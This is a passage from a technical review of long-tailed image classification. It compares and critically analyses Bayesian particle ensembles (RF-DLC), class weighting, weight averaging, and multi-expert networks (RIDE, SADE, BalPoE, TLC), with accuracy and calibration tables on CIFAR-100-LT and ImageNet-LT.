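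Unlike last-layer retraining, ensembling need not reduce accuracy on head classes. The two could also be combined, since averaging the predictions of several retrained networks would still reduce variance.

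## Approximate posteriors built for long-tailed data

Li and Zhang's method does more than average separately trained networks. It approximates the posterior and builds the class frequencies and the costs of different mistakes into the training objective. Li and Zhang (2023) called the first version Long-tailed Bayesian Decision (LBD) in *Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective*. The version in their 2025 paper is RF-DLC. The main results tables of the two papers contain identical figures, so the second paper is not an independent replication of the first.

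### From expected gain to a training loss

Bayesian decision theory picks the decision with the highest gain on average over the posterior. Li and Zhang define the gain from assigning image x to class d, for a network with parameters θ, as

g(d | x, θ) = Πₖ p(k | x, θ)^u(k, d),

where the utility u(k, d) says how good it is to answer d when the true class is k. A table of these values, the utility matrix, is fixed before training. If only accuracy matters, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the gain is simply the probability of class d.

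The usual expected gain averages over θ alone. Li and Zhang also average over images from the test distribution, where all classes are equally common, and call the result the integrated gain. Test images are not available during training, so they use importance sampling, which replaces the average over the test distribution with an average over the training distribution that weights each image by p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y). Since they assume no class-conditional shift, the weight depends only on the class frequencies, and for a balanced test set it is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the image's class. They write the weight more generally as 1/f(n) for any increasing function f, which covers most older schemes for re-weighting the loss.

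Li and Zhang replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjust q to maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the integrated gain. Jensen's inequality, applied twice, gives the bound. Up to a constant, it is

Σᵢ (1/f(nᵢ)) · E_q[ Σₖ u(k, yᵢ) · log p(k | xᵢ, θ) + log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] − KL(q, prior).

Here nᵢ is the size of image i's class, E_q is an average over q, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q is from the prior. The first term in the brackets comes from the gain and the second from the posterior. With the accuracy matrix the two terms are equal, so the objective is twice the class-weighted cross-entropy plus a penalty that keeps q near the prior.

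### Particles and the force between them

The distribution q consists of M networks, the particles. With a bell-curve prior centred on zero, the KL penalty becomes

(λ/M) Σⱼ |θⱼ|² − H.

The first part is a standard penalty on large weights. The second, the entropy H, favors particles that are spread out. Isolated points have no finite entropy, so Li and Zhang treat the particles as draws from a bell curve and use ½ Σ log v, where v is the variance of a parameter across the particles and the sum runs over all parameters. If a parameter is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three particles, v is 0.0067, and doubling the distances between these values raises the entropy by 0.69.

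The slope of this term pushes each particle away from the average of all particles, with a force of

(θⱼ − average) / (M · v).

The force weakens as the particles move apart, so it matters most for parameters on which they nearly agree. It acts just as strongly on parameters that don't affect any prediction.

Li and Zhang found that repulsion disturbed the last stage of training, so they multiply it by exp(−t/τ), where t is the epoch. On CIFAR-100-LT, τ is 40 and training lasts 200 epochs, so the repulsion ends at 0.7 per cent of its initial strength. A particle approximation to the posterior needs the entropy term at full strength when training ends. Without it, each particle moves towards a minimum of its own loss, as in an ordinary ensemble.

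The particles share their first layers to save computation, but on CIFAR-100-LT they share very little. One ResNet-32 has 469,904 parameters, and three particles have 1,408,784 in total. That is 928 fewer than three separate networks, so the shared part has 464 parameters. Training the three particles took 45 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for one network.

The particles also train on the same batches of images in the same order. Ko and colleagues found that the order of the images accounted for most of the variation between their networks. Repulsion may therefore partly make up for the variety that joint training removes.

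### The utility matrix and the False Head Rate

For applications such as disease detection, Li and Zhang assign a utility of −1 to predicting a more common class than the true one. They measure the effect with the False Head Rate, the share of tail images that the network assigns to head classes. This rate does not count confusion between tail classes, so a network that always predicts the rarest class gets the best possible value, zero.

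They place the boundary between head and tail at three points and average the results. On CIFAR-100-LT the average rate was 70.0 per cent for plain cross-entropy and 32.1 per cent for RF-DLC. The labels of the three boundaries are probably the wrong way round, though this does not affect the averages. The paper gives cross-entropy a rate of 91.3 per cent when the tail is 75 per cent of the classes, but its accuracy figures show that the network classifies more than a fifth of those images correctly, so the rate cannot be that high.

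At test time the method picks the class d with the largest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ u(k, d) · log p(k | x, θⱼ).

With the accuracy matrix, this amounts to averaging the logits of the particles, whereas a posterior prediction would average their probabilities.

Taken literally, the rule also makes the −1 penalty raise the head class's score, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Suppose a network gives a head class a probability of 0.6 and a tail class 0.4. Ordinary expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for answering with the head class and 0.4 for the tail class, so it favours the tail class, as intended. The printed rule gives the head class log 0.6 − log 0.4 = 0.41 and the tail class log 0.4 = −0.92, so it favours the head class.

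The results reported for the penalty nevertheless show the intended effect, so the code presumably differs from the formula. The penalty lowered the average False Head Rate on CIFAR-100-LT from 39.1 to 32.1 per cent, with almost no change in overall accuracy. In another set of runs, it raised tail accuracy from 30.0 to 33.7 per cent. Averaging three networks trained with a standard loss for imbalanced data gave a False Head Rate of 40.0 per cent, so without the penalty RF-DLC has hardly any advantage on this measure.

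### Where the accuracy comes from

That standard loss is LDAM, the label-distribution-aware margin loss, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019. During training it subtracts a margin from the logit of the correct class, so that logit must exceed the others by a wider gap. The margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of images in the class, which makes it 3.2 times as large for a class with 5 images as for one with 500. Another baseline is the class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues, which weights images by roughly the inverse of class size, with a discount for overlap between images. RIDE and TLC are multi-expert networks designed for long-tailed data.

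The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT. Each group contains a third of the classes, and most figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Networks | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 38.8 | 68.3 | 38.4 | 10.6 |
| Class-balanced loss | 1 | 42.2 | 62.5 | 44.4 | 20.5 |
| LDAM | 1 | 43.1 | 63.6 | 42.9 | 23.5 |
| Class-balanced loss | 3 | 47.4 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 25.3 |
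| LDAM | 3 | 48.8 | 68.6 | 47.9 | 28.5 |
| TLC | 3 | 48.8 | 69.4 | 49.0 | 28.4 |
| RIDE | 3 | 49.0 | 69.1 | 49.7 | 28.8 |
| RF-DLC | 3 | 50.2 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 30.3 |

Averaging three LDAM networks instead of using one raised accuracy by 5.0 points on each of the head, medium and tail classes. The class-balanced loss shows nearly the same pattern. Averaging removed 14 per cent of the head's errors but only 6 per cent of the tail's. If scarce data left many complementary solutions for the tail, as Li and Zhang argue, one would expect the tail to benefit most.

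RF-DLC's tail accuracy is 19.7 points higher than cross-entropy's, but a single LDAM network provides 12.9 of those points, and averaging three LDAM networks provides another 5.0. RF-DLC adds 1.9 more. Its tail accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. If the LDAM ensemble varies as much, the 1.9-point lead is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence is not conclusive.

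Class weights matter most for overall accuracy. With equal weights for all images, RF-DLC reached 43.3 per cent, about the same as one LDAM network. Weights of 1/log n gave 45.3, 1/√n gave 47.0 and 1/n gave 50.2. The steeper weights greatly improved accuracy on the medium and tail classes and slightly lowered it on the head.

Repulsion hardly changed accuracy, which was 50.15 per cent without it and 50.24 per cent with it. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that pushing experts apart on the same data did not make their ensemble more accurate.

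RF-DLC with the weights of the class-balanced loss scored 49.9 per cent, 2.5 points above three networks trained with that loss itself. Neither the class weights nor repulsion explains the difference, so something else in the training recipe also helps. Li and Zhang chose several settings by grid search and do not say which images they used to compare them.

RF-DLC's advantage on the tail varies across other data sets. It led RIDE by 2.7 points on the tail of CIFAR-10-LT. On the tail of ImageNet-LT it led TLC by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with an imbalance ratio of about 60, RF-DLC scored 44.1 per cent on the tail, and a single network trained with the class-balanced loss scored 44.0. RF-DLC was almost four points more accurate overall.

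### Calibration, overall and by class

Repulsion has a clearer effect on calibration. Li and Zhang varied its strength on CIFAR-100-LT, with three particles each time.

| Strength | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.15 | 13.4 |
| 0.000005 | 50.19 | 13.3 |
| 0.00005 | 50.20 | 12.5 |
| 0.0005 | 50.24 | 10.4 |
| 0.005 | 49.96 | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 48.18 | 10.8 |

The drop from 13.4 to 10.4 per cent is much larger than the variation between runs, which the 2023 paper reports as 0.8 points without repulsion and 0.3 with it. But repulsion may not be the only cause. The papers use the same symbol, λ, for the strength of repulsion in this experiment and for the strength of the weight penalty in their formula. If one number controlled both, the experiment also varied the weight penalty, which lowers confidence by keeping the weights, and therefore the logits, small.

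Three averaged LDAM networks had an ECE of 19.3 per cent, and three averaged networks trained with the class-balanced loss had 17.4 per cent. Even without repulsion, RF-DLC had a much lower ECE than both, so repulsion explains only part of its advantage. Fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions, the last step Rahaman and Thiery recommend, could also narrow these gaps, but Li and Zhang did not do this for any of the methods.

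An appendix to the 2025 paper compares the ECE of three confidence scores by class group. The first is the largest softmax probability, computed, according to the 2023 paper, on a RIDE network. The second is TLC's evidential score, which treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. The third, used by RF-DLC, is the entropy of its averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

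| ECE (%) | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 19.4 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 36.8 |
| Evidential | 21.9 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| RF-DLC | 10.9 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

RF-DLC more than halves calibration error on the tail, which is the best evidence in either paper that the method helps rare classes specifically. The error is still 2.6 times as large on the tail as on the head. The appendix does not name the data set, though RF-DLC's overall figure is close to its result on CIFAR-100-LT. The three rows use different networks as well as different scores. ECE needs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the paper does not explain how it converts entropy into such a confidence.

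The same appendix gives an AUC for each score, which presumably measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. On the tail, the evidential score had a higher AUC than RF-DLC (67.6 per cent against 63.1), although the caption lists RF-DLC as best on all class groups. So on rare classes, RF-DLC's confidence is closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for telling which individual answers to trust. The repulsion experiment has no breakdown by class, so it is unclear whether repulsion improves calibration on the tail or mainly on the head.

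### What class weights do to a posterior

A tail class with five images contributes five factors to the posterior, while a head class with 500 images contributes 500. Class weights remove this difference. If each image is weighted by 1/n, where n is the number of images in its class, and the weights are scaled to add up to the number of training images, each class in CIFAR-100-LT counts as 108 images. Each of the five images in the smallest class then counts as 22 images, and each of the 500 in the largest counts as 0.22.

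In a parameter direction that affects only one class, the posterior's spread is then about 4.7 times too narrow for the smallest class and 2.2 times too wide for the largest. The weighted posterior assigns the same uncertainty to both classes. This weakens Li and Zhang's argument for using a posterior, because they expect many solutions where the data are scarce.

The 2023 paper explicitly targets the posterior given test data, meaning a balanced set as large as the training set. Such a set would contain about 108 different photographs of the rarest species. Counting five photographs 22 times each adds no information about juvenile plumage, which none of them shows.

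The balance between data and prior also depends partly on tuning. Li and Zhang multiply the utility term by 1/α and choose α separately for each data set. They set α to 0.002 on CIFAR-10-LT and 100 on iNaturalist, so the term's weight ranges from 500 to 0.01.

Lazic (2025), in *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models*, studies the same kind of weighting in models small enough for standard Bayesian software. Each observation's probability is raised to a power wᵢ:

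posterior ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^wᵢ.

The powers are inversely proportional to class size and must add up to the number of observations, or the data would count as more or fewer observations than there are. With six examples of one class and two of another, the powers are 0.67 and 2. Lazic concedes that a power above 1 overstates the information in an observation, but argues that the total stays right. The total is right for the whole data set but not for each class, since both classes here count as four observations.

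Lazic simulated 100 observations with two predictors, 13 per cent of them in the rare class, and fitted a logistic regression with and without the weights.

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Recall, rare class | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Recall, common class | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Average of the two recalls | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Share predicted rare (true share 0.13) | 0.03 | 0.37 |
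| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | 0.07 | −2.00 |

The intercept of −2.00 means that the weighted model's log-odds for the rare class are about 2 too high for the original class frequencies. This is close to the logarithm of the class ratio, log(87/13) ≈ 1.9, so the weights had almost exactly the same effect as logit adjustment. They did not change the ranking of the observations. As Lazic points out, the shift in log-odds harms calibration on data with the original frequencies.

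The second example has 96 drug compounds in three mildly imbalanced classes of liver toxicity. The weights raised recall on the most toxic class from 0.22 to 0.52 and lowered recall on the other two combined from 0.93 to 0.79. The spread of the predictions hardly changed.

If weighting mainly shifts the log-odds, one could instead leave the posterior unweighted, so that the five images count as five, then average its predictions and correct for class frequency at the end. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Bayesian neural networks do not by themselves address a shift in class frequencies, so some correction is necessary. Li and Zhang's run with equal weights does not test this alternative, because it had no frequency correction.

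The small number of particles is a separate reason to doubt that RF-DLC approximates a posterior. Li and Zhang used three in most experiments and saw hardly any gain in accuracy beyond six. They note that related particle methods typically use 20. Three is also fewer than in a typical deep ensemble, and the entropy term must estimate each parameter's variance from only three values. Neither paper compares the particles with a posterior from a more exact method, such as long sampling runs on a small network. The accuracy and calibration results show that the method makes useful predictions, but not how close it comes to the posterior.

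### Averaging weights along one training run

One can also build an approximate posterior from a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) trains a network almost to the end, keeps the learning rate high, and averages the parameters from the last epochs. The average tends to lie in a flat region of the loss. Nam, Jang and Lee (2023) tried SWA on long-tailed data in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and with weight averaging.

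| Data set | Last layer | Few-shot classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | as trained | 12.1 → 11.0 | 46.9 → 47.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | retrained, balanced sampling | 26.3 → 26.9 | 50.3 → 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | retrained, logit adjustment | 33.2 → 33.7 | 51.0 → 51.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | as trained | 9.5 → 8.0 | 40.5 → 42.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | retrained, balanced sampling | 15.8 → 20.1 | 42.6 → 46.0 |
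| CIFAR-100-LT | retrained, logit adjustment | 27.3 → 31.4 | 44.4 → 47.6 |

Weight averaging alone slightly worsened performance on the rare classes. It improved performance on them only after Nam and colleagues retrained the last layer with a correction for class imbalance. They conclude that averaging improves the features but that the biased last layer hides the improvement. This may also be why the plain model soups of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues improved performance on rare classes without a separate retraining step, since those networks had trained with logit adjustment from the start.

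On CIFAR-100-LT, the best single network in the table reached 31.4 per cent on few-shot classes. RF-DLC with three particles reached 30.3 per cent on a slightly larger and easier group of classes, but was 2.6 points better overall. Although the training recipes differ, the comparison suggests that one network can be enough to reach this level on rare classes.

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, builds an approximate posterior from the averaged network. It uses a Gaussian centred on the averaged parameters, with variances that match how much each parameter varied during the averaging phase. Nam and colleagues drew sets of feature layers from this Gaussian, combined each with the same retrained last layer, and averaged the predictions. On ImageNet-LT, adding more samples left accuracy about the same but improved the log loss and the ECE. Repulsion between particles also improved calibration and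 left accuracy almost unchanged.

They also measured how much the sampled networks disagreed about each of 20,000 validation images. Disagreement between predicted probabilities correlated at 0.39 with log loss, so predictions varied somewhat more on harder images. Head classes tended to show less disagreement than rarer ones. This directly supports the premise that rare classes are less settled, though the networks are also less accurate on those classes, which can raise disagreement by itself.

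The samples all lie around one solution, and Fort and colleagues found much less variety around a single solution than among networks trained from separate starting points. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, analyse a simplified network whose distribution of predictions can be computed exactly. In some settings, distinct parameter values with low training error produce separate peaks in that distribution, and an approximation with a single peak misses all but one of them.

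Running ten networks for every prediction takes a lot of compute, so Nam and colleagues use the ten sampled networks only when they retrain the last layer. The layer learns to match the spread of those networks' predictions as well as the correct labels. Prediction then takes the same compute as with one network. On ImageNet-LT, this method reduced the ECE to 3.7 per cent, from 7.7 with ordinary logit adjustment on the averaged network, and raised overall accuracy from 51.6 to 52.1 per cent.

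Part of this came from lower accuracy on rare classes. Few-shot accuracy fell from 33.7 to 32.1 per cent on ImageNet-LT and from 31.4 to 23.3 per cent on CIFAR-100-LT, though it rose by a percentage point on iNaturalist. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was almost the same, so the method lost correct answers on tail classes and gained about as many on head and medium classes.

The samples also do not have to come from a posterior. In one test, Nam and colleagues instead passed randomly cropped versions of each image through a single averaged network.

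| Retraining on ImageNet-LT | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling only | 52.3 | 13.2 |
| Varied features from random crops | 53.4 | 6.8 |
| Varied features from SWAG samples | 53.8 | 5.2 |

Random crops gave 70 per cent of the accuracy gain and 80 per cent of the calibration gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from retraining the last layer on varied features, and sampling the parameters adds less.

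Weight decay corresponds to the usual Gaussian prior on the weights, so Nam and colleagues' tests of it are relevant to the choice of prior. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 14.7 to 8.9 per cent and raised many-shot accuracy from 64.7 to 69.4 per cent. On iNaturalist, few-shot accuracy fell from 62.2 to 50.9 per cent. The prior has more influence on what the network learns about a class when the class has only a few images. A posterior for long-tailed data may therefore depend heavily on the strength of weight decay, which most papers choose by overall accuracy.

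### Dropout, Laplace and sampled posteriors

Other approximations to the posterior have been tested less on rare classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) examines whether a class becomes the most uncertain one when it has fewer training examples. It compares three methods, including a Bayesian neural network and MC-dropout. For each class, it takes the test samples that the model assigns to that class and measures how much the class's probability varies.

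On single-cell gene activity data, the Bayesian network's uncertainty rose most specifically for the depleted class with every random seed. MC-dropout was uncertain about every cell and did not single out the depleted class. It did as well as the Bayesian network on sequence data, but its uncertainty scores there were near zero when only one layer used dropout. The measure leaves out rare examples that the model assigns to another class, and these are often the most troublesome errors.

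A posterior does not remove the accuracy gap between classes. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that a Bayesian version of ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 81 per cent but an average recall across classes of only 64 per cent on HAM10000, a heavily imbalanced set of skin-lesion photographs. Adding a loss term that aligns the model's uncertainty with its errors raised accuracy to 85 per cent but average recall only to 66 per cent.

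*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) tested three posterior approximations on a toy problem with 90 points in one class and 10 in the other. They were variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior; a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one solution using the curvature of the loss; and a sampling method that explores the posterior with noisy gradient steps. After inference with each method, the paper applied a decision rule that assigns different penalties to different mistakes to discourage missing the rare class. The rule lowered the average penalty only marginally, and the paper attributes this to the approximations already being good on such a small problem.

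Li and Zhang report a larger difference on CIFAR-100-LT between using the utility matrix only at test time and also using it in training. A Bayesian baseline that used it only at test time reached 24.7 per cent on the tail, or 26.4 with class weights added, against 33.7 for RF-DLC. They do not say how the baseline approximated the posterior.

Class size is also an imperfect guide to where a model will be uncertain. *Class Uncertainty* (2023) averages a model's predictive uncertainty over each class's training examples and reports that this average has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the class's test error, against 0.82 for class size. A larger class that resembles other classes may need more help from a posterior than a class with few but distinctive examples.

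## Experts with a shared backbone and different class priors

Li and Zhang's three particles were almost three full networks. The usual ensembles for long-tailed data need less computation because their members share layers. An image passes once through a common set of early layers, called the backbone, and then through several late branches, called experts. Each expert computes its own logits, and the network averages them.

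Wang, Lian and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known network of this kind, RIDE, in *Long-Tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts*. Its early layers run only once per image, and each branch has a quarter fewer channels than the original late layers. A convolution's computation grows with the product of its input and output channels, so each branch needs about 56 per cent (0.75²) of the computation of the original late layers. On CIFAR-100-LT, four experts need 1.8 times as much computation as one ResNet-32, while four separate networks would need four times as much.

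### Bias and variance over resampled training sets

Wang and colleagues measured how much a long-tailed classifier depends on which training images it gets. For each method, they trained 20 networks, each on a different long-tailed sample of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. The largest class had 300 images, so the smallest had three. For every test image, they found the main prediction, the class that the 20 networks chose most often. Bias is the share of test images on which the main prediction is wrong. Variance is the share of networks that predict a different class from the main prediction, averaged over test images.

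The table gives the bias and the variance for each class group. LDAM, cRT and τ-norm are meant to correct the class imbalance. cRT retrains the last layer on balanced data, and τ-norm rescales that layer's weights.

| Method | Bias, many-shot | Bias, medium-shot | Bias, few-shot | Variance, many-shot | Variance, medium-shot | Variance, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
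| τ-norm | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| cRT | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| LDAM | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| RIDE with LDAM | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

All three corrections lowered the bias on rare classes and raised the variance almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues argue that the variance rises because re-balancing makes a network more sensitive to which few tail images it was trained on. RIDE had lower variance than all three corrections in every group. Its bias on few-shot classes was only slightly lower than cRT's.

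The bias figures also show what a vote would achieve, because one minus the bias is the accuracy of the most common answer among the 20 networks. Set beside the average accuracy of a single network, in per cent, the result is this:

| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57 → 72 | 28 → 39 | 6 → 6 |
| τ-norm | 56 → 72 | 33 → 47 | 16 → 22 |
| cRT | 51 → 68 | 39 → 56 | 17 → 24 |
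| LDAM | 55 → 72 | 32 → 47 | 14 → 19 |
| RIDE with LDAM | 61 → 72 | 39 → 50 | 20 → 26 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, voting added 15 points on common classes and nothing on rare ones. The networks disagreed more about rare classes (a variance of 0.57 against 0.35), as expected when data are scarce, but mostly by choosing different wrong answers. The 20 networks had an advantage over a deep ensemble because they trained on different images and together saw up to 60 images of the smallest class. After a correction for class imbalance, voting added five to seven points on rare classes, still far less than on common ones.

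### What each part of RIDE contributes

RIDE trains its experts together. Applying the loss to the averaged logits made the experts too alike, and the result was no better than a single network of the same size. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each expert its own classification loss and added a term that rewards disagreement. For expert i out of n, this term is

−(1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ), summed over the other experts j,

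where pᵢ holds the expert's class probabilities . Before computing these probabilities, they divide each logit by a temperature that is lower for rarer classes, so differences over rare classes count for more.

On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy rose from 42.0 per cent for one LDAM network to 46.3 for four experts trained with a single loss on their average output. Giving each expert its own loss raised it to 47.8, and adding the diversity term raised it to 48.7. The first step accounts for 4.3 of the 6.7 points, and a single larger network would have given about the same gain as that step.

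The last part is a router, a small network that takes the image features and the average logits of the experts run so far and predicts whether running another expert would help. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict yes when the latest expert was wrong and a later one was right. More than half of the many-shot images used only one expert, while over 76 per cent of the few-shot images used more than one. The router cut the computation for four experts from 1.8 to 1.3 times that of one network and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

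### Experts for different class balances

In RIDE, every expert has the same objective. SADE gives each expert a different one. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, had in mind a driving system trained in a city, where pedestrians are common and fallen rocks rare, and then used in the mountains. They train three experts on the same images:

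- a head-heavy expert, with ordinary cross-entropy, for test data like the training data
- a balanced expert, with balanced softmax
- a tail-heavy expert, with a loss that aims at the class frequencies in reverse order.

The table compares the experts' test accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, in per cent, as Zhang and colleagues measured it for both methods.

| Expert | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
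|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, range of three experts | 63.1–63.9 | 44.7–45.1 | 20.2–20.5 | 43.8–44.3 |
| RIDE, combined | 67.4 | 49.5 | 23.7 | 48.0 |
| SADE, head-heavy | 67.6 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| SADE, balanced | 61.2 | 44.7 | 23.5 | 44.2 |
| SADE, tail-heavy | 14.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 25.8 |
| SADE, combined | 61.6 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 49.4 |

RIDE's experts were almost as accurate as each other in every group, despite the diversity term. SADE's combined network was ten points more accurate than RIDE's on rare classes and six points less accurate on common ones, as usually happens with a stronger class correction.

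SADE may over-correct on this data set. Its tail-heavy expert targets the reversed class frequencies raised to the power λ, which is 2 here. If each expert matched its target exactly, then compared with a balanced prediction, the log-odds of the smallest class against the largest would be 4.6 too low in the head-heavy expert, correct in the balanced one and 9.2 too high in the tail-heavy one. The average would be 1.5 too high, which multiplies the odds of the smallest class by 4.6. Real experts don't match their targets exactly, but the results are biased in the same direction.

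SADE can also change the experts' weights at test time, without labels. Zhang and colleagues noticed that an expert gives more consistent predictions on the classes it is good at. They make two randomly altered copies of each test image and choose the three weights that make the combined predictions for the two copies most alike. On an ImageNet-LT test set imbalanced 50 to 1 in the same direction as the training data, the weights were 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 for the head-heavy, balanced and tail-heavy experts, and accuracy rose by 3.9 points. With the order of classes reversed, the weights were 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. On the balanced ImageNet-LT test set, the weights were almost equal and accuracy did not change. On the balanced CIFAR-100-LT test set, accuracy rose only from 49.4 to 49.8 per cent, so the weighting contributes little to SADE's results on balanced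 data.

### Why opposite priors cancel

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* works out when such a mixture gives a balanced prediction. Its method, BalPoE, assigns each expert a number λ and trains it for test data in which the frequency of class k is proportional to πₖ^λ, where πₖ is the class's share of the training data. With λ = 1 these are the training frequencies, with λ = 0 all classes are equally common, and with λ = −1 the imbalance is inverted. Each expert is trained with the logit-adjusted loss at strength 1 − λ.

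If an expert has learned the training distribution exactly, the derivation of logit adjustment gives its logits as

fₖ(x) = log p(x | k) + λ · log πₖ + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every class and so does not affect the prediction. Averaging the experts' logits gives

average fₖ(x) = log p(x | k) + λ̄ · log πₖ + c̄(x),

where λ̄ is the average of the λ values. If λ̄ is zero, the frequency term disappears and the ensemble picks the class under which the image is most likely. This is the rule with the lowest balanced error.

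Suppose a head class is 100 times as common as a tail class, and a photograph is e times as likely under the tail class as under the head class. On balanced data, the log-odds for the tail class should then be 1. Experts with λ = 1, 0 and −1 give log-odds of −3.6, 1 and 5.6, which average to 1, or a probability of 0.73. Averaging their probabilities instead would give 0.58, because the shifts from the different priors cancel only when logits are averaged.

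It also needs experts with reliable confidence. If the head-heavy expert is over-confident and gives −7.2 instead of −3.6, the average becomes −0.2 and the ensemble picks the head class. Calibration is necessary for the proof but not sufficient, because a calibrated network need not be accurate. The theorem assumes that every expert has learned p_train(y | x), and in that case a single expert with λ = 0 would already be optimal. So the theorem explains why combining experts with opposite priors does no harm, but not why three experts should do better than one.

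### Calibration through mixup

BalPoE trains the experts with mixup to bring them closer to this assumption, since mixup's blended labels discourage extreme confidence. Mixup draws the pairs of images at random, so the average share of each class stays the same and the offsets computed from πₖ remain correct. Variants that favour tail classes in the blend change these shares, which makes the offsets incorrect.

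The table gives overall accuracy and ECE, both in per cent, on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. MiSLAS is a single network whose last layer goes through a second, balanced stage of training with softened labels.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Cross-entropy with mixup | 40.8 | 9.6 |
| MiSLAS | 47.0 | 4.8 |
| BalPoE without mixup | 49.2 | 17.6 |
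| BalPoE with mixup | 52.0 | 4.9 |

Mixup cut BalPoE's expected calibration error (ECE) by almost three quarters and raised its accuracy by 2.8 points. But it improved the calibration of a single ordinary network as much, and MiSLAS is as well calibrated as BalPoE without an ensemble. BalPoE's low ECE therefore comes mostly from mixup, and because it is measured over all classes, it may not hold for the rare ones.

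The paper tests the condition λ̄ = 0 by varying this average. With mixup, test error was lowest when λ̄ was close to zero, as the theorem predicts. Without mixup, it was lowest at λ̄ = −0.25, meaning that the ensemble had to be shifted further towards the tail classes. This fits Bhat and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks favour head classes more than the class counts imply.

### Evidence instead of probabilities

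*Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification* (TLC), by Li, Han and colleagues, takes another approach to confidence by replacing each expert's softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the expert's belief in class k is eₖ/S and its uncertainty is K/S, so the beliefs across all classes and the uncertainty add up to 1. For example, evidence of 6, 1 and 0 for three classes gives S = 10, beliefs of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and an uncertainty of 0.3. An expert with no evidence for any class has an uncertainty of 1.

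Dempster's rule, from a theory of how to combine evidence, merges two experts' uncertainties:

u = u₁ · u₂ / (1 − C),

where C, the conflict, adds up the products of the two experts' beliefs in different classes. If both experts in the example have the same evidence, C is 0.12 and the combined uncertainty falls to 0.10. If the other expert has the evidence reversed (1, 6 and 0), C is 0.37 and the combined uncertainty is 0.14. That is less than half of what either expert had alone, although they now contradict each other. The formula never gives a result above the lower of the two uncertainties. Averaging probabilities treats disagreement the opposite way, as a reason for less confidence, and this seems the safer behaviour for rare classes.

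TLC also saves computation in training, because later experts skip an image once the earlier experts' predictions for it have low uncertainty. The last experts therefore train mostly on harder images, many of them from the tail. Li and colleagues report the ECE on CIFAR-100-LT by class group, in per cent.

| Method | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 24.1 | 14.5 | 23.8 | 34.3 |
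| TLC, 2 experts | 23.2 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| TLC, 3 experts | 22.8 | 24.8 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| TLC, 4 experts | 21.2 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 25.6 |

TLC's calibration error was about nine points lower on the tail and at least seven points higher on the head, so the overall error barely changed. On ImageNet-LT its tail calibration error was only slightly lower (40.1 per cent with four experts, against 42.4). TLC's uncertainty was no better than RIDE's softmax confidence at separating right from wrong tail answers. On the tail of CIFAR-100-LT, the AUC was between 57.5 and 60.0 per cent for TLC and 60.0 for RIDE.

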